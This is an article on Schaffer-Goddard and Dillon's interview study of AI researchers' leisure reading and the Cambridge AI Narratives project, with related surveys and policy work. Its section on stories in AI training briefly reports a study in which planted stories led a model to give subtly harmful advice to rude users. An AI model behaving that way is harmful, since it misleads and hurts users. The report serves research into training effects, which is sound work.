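# Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard and the Cambridge research on AI narratives

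## The Cambridge project on stories about AI

Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard and the literary scholar Sarah Dillon wrote *What AI researchers read*, an interview study of the leisure reading of twenty artificial intelligence (AI) researchers in the United Kingdom. The journal *Interdisciplinary Science Reviews* published it online in 2022 and in its 2023 volume. The study is part of research at the University of Cambridge on AI narratives, meaning fictional and non-fictional stories about intelligent machines and the ideas about AI that they spread. Researchers at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) had argued that such stories affect how people develop, regulate and receive AI. Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard examined the part of that argument about the people who build AI.

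The study matters largely because there was so little other research on the subject. Willard McCarty, the journal's editor, wrote in *AI & SF?* (2022) that people had remarked for decades on the relationship between AI and science fiction. He also repeated Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard's observation that empirical studies of it had been lacking.

### The centre and the project

CFI studies how AI may affect human societies, on topics from autonomous weapons to democracy. It opened in October 2016 with a £10 million grant from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research funder. Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy lists CFI's partners as Oxford, Imperial College London and the University of California, Berkeley. CFI is now one of three centres in Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, which opened in 2023.

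In 2017 CFI and the Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences, started the AI Narratives project to study how people portray AI and what effect the portrayals have. The project began with questions that came up in the Society's public discussions about machine learning, the branch of AI in which computers learn from examples. In an article for the Royal Society (2017), Susannah Odell, a policy adviser there, explained the project's premise that the stories available at a given time, and the people who tell them, "can affect the course of technology development and uptake in subtle ways".

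Stephen Cave, then CFI's executive director, was one of the project's leads, and Claire Craig, the Society's chief science policy officer, led the Society's side. Kanta Dihal, who had written a doctoral thesis on the stories of quantum physics, was the project's postdoctoral researcher. According to her profile at The Conversation, she also coordinated CFI's research projects. The project used a scheme of hopes and fears that Cave and Dihal published for sorting stories about AI.

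Dillon came from the university's English faculty. The faculty's announcement, *Dr Sarah Dillon to join Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, describes her as co-project lead and senior research fellow on a project that would run from 2017 to 2020. For the academic year 2018–19 the faculty seconded her to CFI, where she directed AI: Narratives and Justice, the programme that included the project. Her CFI profile mentions a book in preparation, *Narrative Knowledge*, on how literature influences AI researchers. Her current publication list, in the Cambridge Faculty of English's *Prof. Sarah Dillon*, has no book of that title, but it includes the study with Schaffer-Goddard and a book in progress on the literary influences on the computing pioneer Alan Turing.

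The first phase covered only the English-speaking West. A successor, Global AI Narratives, began in 2018 with funding from the Templeton World Charity Foundation and the AI company DeepMind, and with plans for ten workshops outside the UK and North America. Dihal was its principal investigator until 2022, according to Imperial College London's *Dr Kanta Dihal*. In describing the new project, the Templeton World Charity Foundation stated that public perceptions "will largely determine how AI technology is developed, used, and regulated". This is a much stronger claim than Odell's earlier "subtle ways", and nothing in the first project's results explains the difference.

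Schaffer-Goddard's documented connection to the project is limited to co-authorship with Dillon and one workshop presentation. The project's main publication, the Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, lists Schaffer-Goddard as a speaker at the third of four workshops, held in July 2017 as part of CFI's annual conference. It gives the affiliation as "University of Cambridge", without mentioning CFI. Schaffer-Goddard does not appear in its list of the project team or its statement of who paid the CFI researchers, so the record does not establish that Schaffer-Goddard held a post at the centre. The interview study did fall within the project's scope. *From Homer to HAL*, a University of Cambridge feature on the project, mentions work on what AI researchers read "and how this influences their research (or not)".

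### The report of December 2018

*Portrayals and perceptions of AI* has seven authors: Craig, Cave, Dihal, Dillon, Jess Montgomery, Beth Singler and Lindsay Taylor. It draws on the four workshops, which brought together more than 150 people between May 2017 and May 2018, among them computer scientists, historians, journalists, policymakers and artists. The authors state that it is not a systematic review of the research. Many of its conclusions are the considered opinions of workshop participants, and are mostly phrased that way ("can", "may", "might").

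They define narrative broadly enough to include newspaper pictures and officials' promises as well as novels. They find three patterns in Western stories about AI. The machines usually have humanlike bodies, from the golden attendants in Homer's *Iliad* to the Terminator. The plots tend to be either extremely hopeful or extremely fearful. The storytellers, heroes and machines also show little diversity. Stock pictures of robots tend to show a white plastic man, and female robots are often conventionally beautiful.

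The extremes form pairs of hopes and fears, following a scheme that Cave and Dihal had published. People hope that AI will lengthen their lives but fear losing their humanity in the process. They hope for freedom from work but fear becoming obsolete. They hope for machines that gratify every desire but fear that people will turn away from one another. They also hope for new means of defence but fear that the machines will enslave or destroy us. Control is a theme in all four pairs. One speaker at the first workshop had analysed the subtitles of a large collection of films and found that control, or its loss, was a recurring motif in those about AI.

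The authors give several reasons why the same stories keep coming back. Film studios back projects that resemble earlier successes, and newspapers short of time and advertising income use a familiar picture. Conflict holds attention, while a perfect world makes a dull plot. Giving the machine a body also helps on screen, because an actor has to play it. People from groups with less access to training, money and platforms find it harder to get other stories heard.

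The warnings depend on the authors' next claim, that the popular stories concern either a small corner of AI research or things that are "decades if not centuries away". Talk of humanoid robots draws attention away from the problems that people already have with AI, such as biased decisions and loss of privacy. The claim is partly a description of the stories and partly a forecast about the technology. The forecast has held up poorly, and a story about very capable machines is harder to dismiss as a distraction now than it was in 2018. The point about humanoid robots has held up better, because most AI systems still have no bodies.

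The authors argue that inflated hopes can encourage over-promising, and that the public may lose confidence in the technology and its advocates when those promises fail. They add that misplaced fears can lead people to argue about the wrong things or to turn down useful applications.

Their recommendations are mild by comparison, and nearly all are about how to talk to the public. They say that controlling public stories is neither achievable nor desirable. They want researchers and journalists to be open about uncertainty, and they want a wider range of authors and characters. They suggest other pictures of intelligence, such as an ant colony or a business, and stories about AI's everyday uses. They also ask for more public discussion of the kind the Royal Society had run, media training for scientists, and money set aside for public engagement in large AI research programmes.

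### Researchers, the public and policymakers

The authors write that stories about AI form an ecosystem that "influences its research, reception and regulation". This combines three claims, that stories affect what AI researchers do, what the public believes, and what policymakers decide. Any one of them could be true without the others, so each needs its own evidence. A film might frighten millions of people without affecting any laboratory's research, and a novel that few have heard of might lead one reader into robotics.

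They reason that most members of the public know little about how AI works, and so form their expectations from the applications they have used and the stories they have heard. The Royal Society's own public discussions support the claim that people know little. For the claim about where expectations come from, they rely on the authority of a 2018 report by a House of Lords committee on AI, not on a measurement. The worry about control in the film subtitles also came up when members of the public discussed machine learning. This suggests a link, but films may have taught people the fear, or screenwriters could know what people are already afraid of. A later survey, *Scary Robots*, asked the UK public directly how far they shared such hopes and fears.

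The paper also includes three case studies of other technologies, based on the recollections of scientists and others who took part in the debates. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, promised that nuclear power would produce energy "too cheap to meter". It did not, and critics were still quoting the line decades later. People used debates about genetically modified crops to voice wider worries about corporate power. In the case of climate change, scientists and the public understood words like "uncertainty" and "low confidence" differently.

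These cases make it plausible that a way of talking about a technology can last, but they are much weaker evidence that the talk caused the public's attitude. The bombing of Hiroshima came before Strauss's remarks about nuclear power, and the accidents at Windscale, Chernobyl and Fukushima came after them. People who distrust nuclear power may be responding to those events, and the authors acknowledge that AI has no comparable record of destruction. Large companies did play a major part in developing modified crops, so a story about corporate control was partly accurate. Separating the effect of the stories from the effect of the facts would require a case where the stories did not match the facts, and the authors do not look for one. All three cases also concern non-fiction, as the authors point out, so we can learn little from them about novels and films.

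The claim about policymakers has the least support. The authors say stories can influence politicians directly or through their voters. False hopes might persuade a government to leave the industry alone when it needed supportive rules or restraint. False fears might lead to rules that stifle the industry, or to years spent regulating something that never needed regulation. Research money might go to whatever is prominent in the stories. All of this is reasonable, but the authors name no AI law, funding decision or minister that a story influenced, and they cite no sources in the passage on regulation and funding.

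Their closest example is again nuclear power, where they report that hopes and fears influenced the regulations that followed. Some participants thought the fear had done good, because it pushed the industry to take safety seriously. If they were right, an exaggerated story can lead to better policy, which complicates the case against exaggeration. Dihal gave a more concrete example in the Cambridge feature, a 100-page US Navy report that refers to the laws of robotics Isaac Asimov invented for his fiction. The reference doesn't show whether his fiction changed anything the Navy did.

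According to the report's summary, exaggerated hopes and fears may contribute to misinformed debate, with "potentially significant consequences" for research, funding and regulation. The wording of the announcement published with it, the Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), is less careful because it omits "potentially".

In the Cambridge feature, Singler, a co-author of the report who made films about AI, gave the strongest version of the claim that stories affect researchers: young white men write most AI stories, for an audience like themselves, and this "directly influences AI researchers and the research they do". The report is more guarded. It says that stories can inspire people in the field, and that biased ones "might influence who will choose to enter the AI workforce", but gives no source for either remark. It does cite "qualitative research presented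 at workshop 3" as indicating that the influence of science fiction is "significant and distributed" and may contribute to the field's lack of diversity. The footnote cites *What AI researchers read*, which was then unpublished. The report cites the same paper for the idea that researchers can use well-known stories to start explaining their work. The only other support is an unpublished master's dissertation on the literary influences on one of Turing's essays.

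The 2018 report's account of how stories affect the people who build AI rested almost entirely on Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard's interviews. In *Tell me what you read (or watch) and I will tell you* (2022), Dillon wrote that claims of direct influence, in which an author imagines a device and an engineer then builds it, are very rare and often turn out to be apocryphal. People credit Arthur C. Clarke's fiction with inventing the communications satellite, for example, but Clarke proposed it in a letter to the magazine *Wireless World* in 1945. In their interviews, Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard looked for less dramatic kinds of influence, such as on the choice of a career.

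The 2018 paper acknowledges that this evidence is thin. Its suggestions for future work include a large quantitative survey of how science fiction affects researchers' careers, choice of problems and ethical thinking. It says that only more research of that kind would provide a basis for recommending ways to use stories to make the field more diverse.

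## The interviews with twenty AI researchers

Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard interviewed twenty practising AI researchers in the UK about what they read in their spare time. From the answers they drew six roles that literature plays in the field: research focus, career choice, community formation, science communication, ethical thinking, and the modelling of sociotechnical futures, in which a technology and the society around it change together. They call this a pilot study in *What AI researchers read*, intended to find categories and questions for larger studies. They propose the six roles as the basis of a taxonomy and do not try to measure how common each is.

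The interviews are probably much older than the paper. The 2018 Royal Society report drew on research from the study presented at the July 2017 workshop, so at least some of the interviews had probably taken place by then, five years before the journal published the results. The gap matters most for what the interviewees said about choosing a career. They entered AI when most people knew it mainly from stories, whereas a student today can try the technology before reading any fiction about it.

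The authors combined the new interviews with a synthesis of existing evidence for each role. The two kinds of evidence have different weaknesses. Well-known cases of a book influencing a scientist are a poor guide to what is typical, because they are well known partly for making good stories. The interviewees did not need such a story to take part, but there were only twenty of them.

### Six roles for literature

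Dillon described the findings in her 2022 article, and the opinions in it are hers alone. She uses "literature" to include film and television.

Research focus covers reading that informs existing work or opens a new direction. One interviewee was working on network technology when William Gibson published *Neuromancer* (1984), a novel about a hacker who plugs his mind into a shared virtual world. This researcher said that the team did not get its research ideas from the book, but that it made them think about a cooler interface. The claim is more believable because it is modest, although the researcher was probably recalling something from about thirty years earlier. Another interviewee, who worked on affective computing (systems that recognise or respond to human emotion), said that Agatha Christie's detective novels had improved her understanding of human behaviour. Nobody could infer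 her field from that reading, although the title of Dillon's article implies that you can tell what people research from what they read.

The older evidence for this role includes the influence of cyberpunk, the genre of *Neuromancer*, on people working in virtual reality. Dillon singles out Vernor Vinge's novella *True Names*. She also mentions Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, who took up the idea of a space elevator from Arthur C. Clarke's fiction. Minsky spent six months with scientists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory trying, without success, to design a pulley that would haul things into space.

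Career choice means that reading encourages someone to enter the field. Isaac Asimov's robot stories were an important reason one interviewee wanted to specialise in cognitive robotics, the study of robots that can reason and learn. Dillon describes this as becoming "the real Susan Calvin", after the robot psychologist in the stories. Her older evidence is a television documentary, *How William Shatner Changed the World*, in which scientists and technologists discuss such influences. Shatner played Captain Kirk in *Star Trek*, and people who agree to appear in a programme with that title are unlikely to deny that *Star Trek* influenced them.

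Community formation concerns the stories that researchers share. Science fiction gives them references for explaining ideas to colleagues and students. One of the UK's major AI research centres has named two communal areas after Asimov and Iain M. Banks, whose Culture novels describe a society run by benevolent AIs. An interviewee took the names as a signal that it was important to read these authors. This is some of the firmest evidence in the article, because anyone can check the names and the interviewee was describing her own understanding of them.

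Dillon reports that "many interviewees" discussed the role of stories in science communication. They mentioned *Frankenstein*, *The Terminator*, *Star Wars* and *Robot & Frank*, a film about an elderly man and his robot carer. These stories sometimes influenced the researchers themselves. Researchers also had to know them to talk to the public, either as examples or as a starting point for explaining why real AI is nothing like that. A researcher may need to know *The Terminator* because the audience does, even if the film has had no effect on the research. This kind of influence depends at least as much on what the public watches as on what researchers read for pleasure.

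Dillon goes further and writes that enduring stories about AI have "a significant influence on the development, communication and reception" of the research. The interviews support the claim about communication and offer some examples of influence on development. They are weak evidence about reception because the interviewees were researchers, not members of the public.

Ethical thinking covers the use of stories to think through questions about AI research, including which direction it should take and what it might lead to. One interviewee said that the films of Andrei Tarkovsky had helped with thinking about minds in a way that philosophical writing had not. Another said that Gustave Flaubert's *Madame Bovary*, whose heroine is ruined partly because she believes the romances she reads, had helped to cultivate an ethical self-consciousness. Dillon does not describe a decision that either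 researcher made differently as a result, so the examples are evidence that stories affected how the researchers thought, but not how they acted. She suggests that teachers could use literature to prepare science students for the ethical questions in their work.

When interviewees discussed the futures their research could lead to, they mostly mentioned science fiction, including Banks's Culture novels and Kim Stanley Robinson's Mars trilogy, which follows the settlement of Mars over generations. Novels of this kind can show how work, government and family life might change together, which technical forecasts rarely do. The exception was the Bloomsbury group, the circle of English writers and artists around Virginia Woolf. The group's life and writing served as a model for a future without work, and several members had some experience of living without needing a job because they had private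 incomes.

### The works that came up most

A figure in Dillon's article gives the total number of mentions of each literary work and the number of interviewees who mentioned it. If one interviewee brought up *Neuromancer* six times and nobody else did, all six mentions would come from a single person. The number of interviewees is therefore the better guide to which books researchers have in common.

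According to Dillon, the interviews suggest that the dominant stories are mostly by white Anglo-American men. She accepts that a shared knowledge of science fiction helps hold a research community together, but she worries that the same books may draw some people into the field and keep others out, and she asks for more research on this. The interviews could not have settled the matter, because they included only people already working in the field and so missed anyone the shared references had put off entering it.

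Psychologists have studied those missing people more directly, though in computer science generally rather than in AI. *Cultural stereotypes as gatekeepers* (Cheryan, Master and Meltzoff, 2015) describes an experiment in which undergraduates who were not studying computer science entered a classroom in Stanford's computer science department. The room contained *Star Trek* posters, science fiction books and stacked soda cans for half of them, and nature posters, neutral books and water bottles for the other half. Women who saw the first set of objects expressed significantly less interest in majoring in computer science than women who saw the second, but the objects made no difference to the men's interest.

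This makes the gatekeeper worry much more plausible. It also fits what the interviewee said about the rooms named after Asimov and Banks, since in both cases people took their surroundings as a clue to what the field expected of them. But the experimenters changed the posters, books and drinks together, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from science fiction. They also measured stated interest, not whether anyone later enrolled.

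In another experiment that Cheryan and colleagues describe, undergraduate women talked for about two minutes with an actor posing as a computer science student. Some of the actors fitted the stereotype, with glasses, video games as a hobby and a T-shirt reading "I code therefore I am". Women who met one of these actors were less interested in computer science than women who met an actor with a plain T-shirt and more sociable hobbies, and the difference was still there two weeks later. It was equally strong whether the actor was a man or a woman. If shared books have a similar effect, adding female authors to the list might do little for newcomers who still take it as a sign that only one type of person belongs.

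Another possibility is that the list mainly reflects who works in AI. People from similar backgrounds tend to have read similar books before they enter a field. The books could then have little effect on who enters, although they might still make others less comfortable staying. Even a field with many science fiction fans includes people who dislike the genre. In *Evidencing the interaction between science fiction enthusiasm and career aspirations*, Stanway (2022) surveyed UK astronomers and estimated that science fiction references might put off about 10 to 20% of their colleagues.

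### What the Asimov example can show

If Asimov's stories led someone into cognitive robotics, then fiction changed who builds AI. There is no particular reason to doubt that the interviewee, a working researcher, read the stories and regards them as a key influence. But the account can't show whether the same person would have gone into robotics without them.

The simplest alternative is that the interest in robots came first. A child who already likes robots will go looking for stories about them, and the adult will remember the stories and the interest together. In an earlier survey that Stanway carried out among 36 members of the astronomy group at the University of Warwick, some said that their interest in science had come before their interest in science fiction. Others said that real events such as the Moon landings, or factual programmes such as Carl Sagan's *Cosmos*, had affected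 them more than fiction.

Memory could also produce the same account. Groß and Bayen (2021), in *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, describe hindsight bias as a tendency for what we know now to distort our view of what we knew before, so that we feel we "knew it all along". To a roboticist looking back on childhood, the robot books stand out, while the pirate stories that the same child may have enjoyed just as much seem irrelevant. According to *Complexity in simulation-based education*, the psychologists Roese and Vohs found that simple, linear explanations make an outcome seem inevitable and so strengthen the bias. "I read about robots, so I became a roboticist" is an explanation of this kind.

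A more general difficulty is that people may not know why they did something. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed evidence that people have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. They proposed that people who explain their own behaviour often rely on a theory of what would plausibly cause it. Asimov's influence is a very plausible cause of a career in robotics, and a researcher could name him for that reason alone. But Nisbett and Wilson also held that people's explanations will be accurate when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible, and a beloved set of robot stories is both. Their argument is therefore a reason to be unsure about the interviewee's account, but not to reject it.

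The detail about Susan Calvin makes the account somewhat more credible. A general liking for robots would explain a career in robotics, but it wouldn't as easily explain wanting to be an expert on how robots think, which is Calvin's job in the stories. The connection could still come from hindsight, since someone who ended up in cognitive robotics has good reason to remember Calvin in particular. Something written at the time, such as a school essay or a university application, would be much better evidence than a memory.

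Asking more people the same question would not remove these problems. At the UK's National Astronomy Meeting in July 2022, Stanway invited astronomers to place a sticker in a box on a poster. The sticker's position showed how much they loved or loathed science fiction and how far it had influenced their career or life choices. Of the 239 who responded, 93% were on the positive side for liking it and 69% for influence. But each sticker is a self-report, like the Asimov account, and Stanway did not ask for reasons. If astronomers tend to overrate the influence of the books they loved as children, a larger sample will only give a more precise measure of that error.

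Stanway cites a 2019 survey with very different results, for which Lindy Orthia recruited people interested in both science and the television series *Doctor Who*. Between 75 and 78% of those who answered said that the programme had had no effect on their choice of career or education. The difference may come partly from asking about one programme instead of a whole genre, and probably also from whom each survey reached. Stanway asked people who had become scientists, while only 35% of Orthia's sample worked in a science-oriented job. The twenty interviews include no readers who took up other careers, so they cannot show whether reading Asimov leads people into robotics.

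### What a sample of twenty can show

Even if every interviewee remembered perfectly, twenty people could not show how common an influence is. As an illustration, suppose that the twenty were a random sample of AI researchers in the UK, which Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard do not claim, and that exactly one of them described a particular influence. The obvious estimate is that 5% of researchers have experienced it. To find the range of true shares $p$ that would fit this result, we can ask how low or high $p$ could be before the result became very unlikely. The usual 95% standard allows a 2.5% chance at each end:

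$$1-(1-p)^{20}=0.025 \quad\text{gives}\quad p\approx 0.1\%$$

$$(1-p)^{20}+20p(1-p)^{19}=0.025 \quad\text{gives}\quad p\approx 25\%$$

The first line is the chance that at least one of twenty interviewees mentions the influence, and the second is the chance that at most one does. So a single mention would be compatible with an influence that affects anywhere from one researcher in a thousand to a quarter of the field.

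Twenty interviews are much better for finding out what kinds of influence exist. On the same assumption, an influence that affects 10% of researchers has an 88% chance of coming up at least once ($1-0.9^{20}$), while one that affects 2% has only about a 33% chance. The six roles therefore probably include the most common ones and may omit rarer ones, which is acceptable in a pilot study. Volunteers could differ from a random sample in either direction, but people who enjoy novels are probably more willing to give an interview about them, which would make literature seem more important than it is.

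Dillon writes that the taxonomy needs further testing, including with different media, different groups of people and other scientific fields. The 2018 Royal Society report proposed a large survey whose list of topics is nearly the same as the six roles. This overlap does not independently confirm the taxonomy, because the report drew on the same research.

The published study gives a reason to change the survey. The Royal Society proposal covered only science fiction, so a questionnaire based on it would have missed Agatha Christie, *Madame Bovary* and the Bloomsbury group. The study also lists imagining whole future societies as a separate role, while the earlier list had only "social and ethical thinking". Most of the 2018 report concerns the public, but the interviews give examples of how stories may reach researchers. None of the six roles involves ministers, regulators or funding bodies,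 so the claim that stories influence AI policy needs other evidence.

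## Other evidence, and how the study has been received

Nobody else seems to have asked a group of AI researchers what they read for pleasure. The closest evidence comes from published papers, archives and interviews on related subjects, and most of it relates to only one or two of Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard's six roles.

### Papers, archives and interviews

Looking at what researchers wrote at the time avoids relying on memory. In *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science-Fiction in HCI Literature*, Jordan, Mubin and colleagues (2018) searched the papers of CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers. They looked for "science fiction" and five variant spellings. Of 5,812 papers in the main proceedings, 83 contained one of the terms. In 31 of those the mention was irrelevant, for example because a film recommendation system listed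 science fiction as a genre. The other 52 were 0.9% of the total, and only ten of them dealt with robots or AI.

A few of the 52 papers are good evidence that fiction can affect what researchers work on. One team wrote in 2008 that its technique for folding space on a computer display came from Frank Herbert's *Dune*, in which ships cross the galaxy by folding space. But 31 of the papers named no particular work, and many of the mentions do little more than introduce a topic. Another team, for example, remarked that companion robots used to exist only in science fiction.

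The influence may be larger than the low count suggests. Researchers have little reason to credit a novel in a technical paper, and Jordan and colleagues suspect that most of the inspiration goes unmentioned. Their search also missed any paper that named *The Terminator* without using the words "science fiction", and it was even less suited to finding references to other literature. One paper that refers to Agatha Christie's Miss Marple stories came up only because it also mentions science fiction. The search also couldn't detect an influence on someone's choice of career, which nobody would report in a conference paper. In *Investigating the Intersection of Science Fiction, Human-Computer Interaction and Computer Science Research*, Jordan (2018) planned a larger study of 1,400 engineering and computing papers but left interviews with researchers to future work.

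Archives can reveal reading that researchers never mention in their papers. For the doctoral dissertation *A Humanities-Centered History of Early AI*, Wiscomb (2021) assembled about 37,000 documents from the papers of Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, and compared his writing with about 450 books from his library. Wiscomb connects the Greek and Roman tragedies that Simon read and translated to his first book, *Administrative Behavior*, and traces that book's picture of the individual into Logic Theorist, an early AI program he helped write. Simon also discussed free will with the Argentine author Jorge Luis Borges.

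This supports Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard's decision to ask about more than science fiction. Wiscomb's conclusion that literature "profoundly shaped" Simon's science is harder to establish, since Simon might have reached the same theory of decisions without it. He was also unusual in being a political scientist by training who translated classical drama.

Historians have also studied the influence of a single story. In *True Risks?*, an essay on early fiction about cyberspace, Abbate collects testimony from readers of Vernor Vinge's *True Names* (1981), the novella that Dillon had singled out. In the novella, expert hackers meet in a virtual world that looks like a land of castles and magic. Mark Pesce, who helped create an early standard for three-dimensional graphics, wrote that he and others had devoted their careers to realising Vinge's vision. The designers of Habitat, an online game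 from 1985, named the novella as an inspiration and put Vinge's face on the game's money. Tim May, a physicist who became a campaigner for cryptography, used Vinge's phrase "True Name" in his 1988 manifesto.

Marvin Minsky is the AI researcher among them, but his case is less clear. He gave a speech about *True Names* and wrote an afterword for the 1983 edition, in which he compared Vinge's network to his own model of the human mind. But he was already about to publish that model, so he seems to have recognised his idea in the story and used the story to explain it. That is closer to science communication than to an influence on his research.

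All four accounts appear in an anniversary edition of the novella, so they come from its admirers. Vinge also taught computer science and based the story on a real conversation with a stranger on a shared computer, so some readers may have valued *True Names* partly as an expert's forecast. That is hard to separate from the effect of the fiction. Abbate adds that none of the computer scientists who contributed to the edition were women. She thinks science fiction has probably done more to reinforce the image of computing as a field for male "geeks" than to challenge it. This fits Dillon's worry about gatekeeping, but Abbate does not test it.

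The closest study in form is Ady and Rice's *Interdisciplinary Methods in Computational Creativity* (2023). They interviewed 22 researchers in North America and Europe, most of whom build AI systems based on ideas from human psychology, such as curiosity or forgetting. Half of the 22 worked mainly on creativity. The researchers said their definitions of these ideas came mostly from scholarship, popular non-fiction and journalism. Many mentioned Margaret Boden's account of creativity as novelty, value and surprise. One said that Michael Tomasello's *Becoming Human*, a book about how children differ from other primates, was "making the rounds among AI-psychology academics". Another was more likely to learn from a newspaper profile of an artist than from a book of art history.

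Ady and Rice report no novels or films among these sources. They asked about literature and personal experience in general, so interviewees could have mentioned learning from a novel but weren't prompted to. Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard's interviewees knew that the subject was leisure reading. The two sets of answers are compatible, and together suggest that fiction may be a small part of what AI researchers draw on, at least when they define technical concepts. The studies agree on the broader point that researchers' reading can influence their work. In AIhub's *Researching interdisciplinary methods in computational creativity* (2023), Rice said that researchers' "personal habits, interests and reading patterns" show up in the machines they build.

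Ady and Rice also found that many of their interviewees relied on the idea that we can explain a mind at several "levels", from neurons up to the task it performs. Some cited the scientists who had developed this idea for computing, but many used it without mentioning a source and perhaps without noticing. People interviewed about their influences may therefore overlook one that has become familiar, as well as exaggerate one that makes a good story.

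*Expert views about missing AI narratives* summarises interviews in which Chubb and two co-researchers asked experts which AI stories the public doesn't hear. The experts said the dominant stories present AI either as a cure for every problem or as robots that take people's jobs. They wanted more stories about everyday uses, although one observed that "no-one likes a boring story". The experts' complaint is much the same as the one in the 2018 Royal Society report. Chubb also writes that science fiction influences policy decisions and the development of robots, but gives no example of either. The experts were discussing public stories, not their own reading, so their answers don't bear directly on the interview study.

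### Surveys of the public and of researchers

In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Dihal and Kate Coughlan of the BBC reported a survey of 1,078 people, weighted to represent the UK population. They gave respondents a one-sentence version of each of the four hopes and four fears in Cave and Dihal's scheme. They found that 55% had heard that AI might replace the need for humans, and 44% that computers might become more powerful than us. Only two of the eight ideas, an easier life and a longer life, excited more people than they worried. The figures show which ideas were circulating in 2019, before most people had used a chatbot, but not whether respondents had met them in films, news reports or conversations.

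The survey has one small piece of evidence about fiction. When 622 people described AI as they would to a friend, a quarter mentioned robots but only 14, about 2%, mentioned fiction. Every title they named was a film or television series. The researchers considered this too few answers to draw any conclusion.

A different question can produce a very different result. Jordan and colleagues describe a 2017 study of 22 people who had attended a match of the board game Go between a human and a machine. When asked for their impressions of the term "AI", most described watching science fiction films. The results may differ because a friend who asks what AI is wants a definition, while people asked for their impressions can say whatever comes to mind. In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) draw on interviews with young adults to distinguish what people can imagine from what they think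 is likely. Someone may think first of Skynet, the murderous AI in *The Terminator*, without expecting anything like it to happen.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger and more recent survey of researchers' own opinions. It covered more than 4,000 AI researchers and compared some of their answers with existing surveys of the public. The two groups differed on AI's potential benefits but agreed on its risks to an extent that surprised the team, which had expected marked differences. When asked what worried them most, only 3% of the researchers named existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival.

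The survey neither supports nor weakens the interview study, since the answers don't show what anyone had read or watched. We might expect that figure to be higher if films about murderous machines strongly affected what researchers worry about, but a researcher can take the possibility of extinction seriously and still worry more about something more immediate.

### Storylistening and policy

Dillon's main work on policy is with Claire Craig, who led the Royal Society's side of the AI Narratives project. They use the word "storylistening" for gathering evidence from stories to inform public decisions. *Storylistening* (Dillon and Craig, 2022) describes four functions that make stories useful for this.

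The first function is framing. A story can offer a new point of view on a problem and so change which questions people ask about it. Stories also help create collective identities, and studying them can show what holds a group together. A third function is modelling, in which a story gives a simplified picture of how something works. Jane Austen's novels, for example, show the social rules of middle-class life in early nineteenth-century England but leave out war and colonialism. Finally, stories help people anticipate possible futures, as N. K. Jemisin's *Broken Earth* novels do for societies that face disasters on timescales longer than a human life.

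Dillon and Craig don't rely on the usual claim that novels make readers kinder, for which they say there is surprisingly little evidence, and they accept that a story does not provide scientific knowledge. They want experts on narrative to judge which stories are a fair guide to a given problem, as statisticians judge whether a sample represents a population.

Dillon and Craig mostly argue that stories should inform policy, and they offer a few anecdotes as evidence that stories already have. They write that the film *Contagion* helped Matt Hancock, the UK's health secretary early in the Covid-19 pandemic, to recognise the importance of an early vaccine strategy. That is plausible, but his scientific advisers would probably have told him about vaccines anyway. Dillon and Craig also write that Nevil Shute's *On the Beach* (1957), a novel about the aftermath of a nuclear war, informed US policy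 in the 1960s alongside Herman Kahn's calculations of death rates. Neither example is about AI, and for the second they do not name a decision that changed. It would also be difficult to separate the novel's effect from that of Kahn's figures.

They also suggest that paying attention to novels and films about finance might have helped people foresee the 2008 crash. Perhaps it would have, but people would have needed to know beforehand which of the many stories about money to take seriously.

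*Storylistening* (Dillon, 2022), a conference paper with the same main title, applies the method to AI. Dillon argues that governments and companies should use science fiction to think about possible futures, with the same caution they need when using scientific models. This could be good advice even if no novel has ever affected an AI law. Dillon and Craig describe deliberate storylistening as rare, and note that none of the 269 chapter authors of a major 2018 report on climate change came from the humanities. Their work is therefore better evidence that governments neglect stories as a source of advice than that stories have changed what governments do.

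### Stories in the training of AI systems

Fiction can also affect AI more directly, when developers train models on stories or give them rules based on stories. In *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) had a language model recall decisions that machines make in 824 works, mostly science fiction, and write rules of conduct from them. With such rules in its instructions, a model's choices agreed with human judgements 95.8% of the time, up from 79.4%. But the first model worked from memory and got some plots wrong, so what it had already learned about good behaviour may account for much of the improvement. Controlled experiments on training give clearer evidence. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people, 100 of which had a helpful character give subtly harmful advice after an insult. The model then gave harmful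 advice in 16% of conversations with rude users, compared with 0.9% after training on harmless stories alone. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added documents about well-behaved AI to a model's training data and cut its harmful choices on test questions from 45% to 9%, but science fiction was only one of several kinds of document. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) reduced bad behaviour with stories about admirable AIs. They think that Anthropic's Claude models most likely learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction, though their experiment doesn't test this. None of these studies examines how researchers' leisure reading affects their work, so they can't confirm the interview study.

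### Reception since 2022

In August 2022 McCarty told Humanist, an email discussion group for the digital humanities, that Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard had "rigorously pursued" the biographical question of what AI researchers read. He is the journal's editor, so his praise is not independent. He then raised a question about what he called the "perpetual futurity of AI".

McCarty quoted the computer scientist Hector Levesque, who had defined AI, perhaps jokingly, as the study of how to make computers behave as they do in the movies. If that is the aim, the field is always working towards something that so far exists only in fiction. McCarty wrote that some people would see this as conflicting with the permanent achievements of the natural sciences, and others as helping to produce them. Interviews about leisure reading could not settle this question because it concerns the goals of the whole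 field. McCarty was also writing three months before the release of ChatGPT, when AI seemed more like something that would always be in the future than it does now.

McCarty had asked for studies of AI and science fiction, but the replies in *artificial intelligence and science fiction* (Baker, Royar and Schaffer, 2022) contained other material. David Baker listed novels and stories, and Robert Royar added the 1970 film *Colossus: The Forbin Project*. Henry Schaffer linked to an article about asking GPT-3, an early large language model, to write an academic paper about itself. None of them discussed the interview study.

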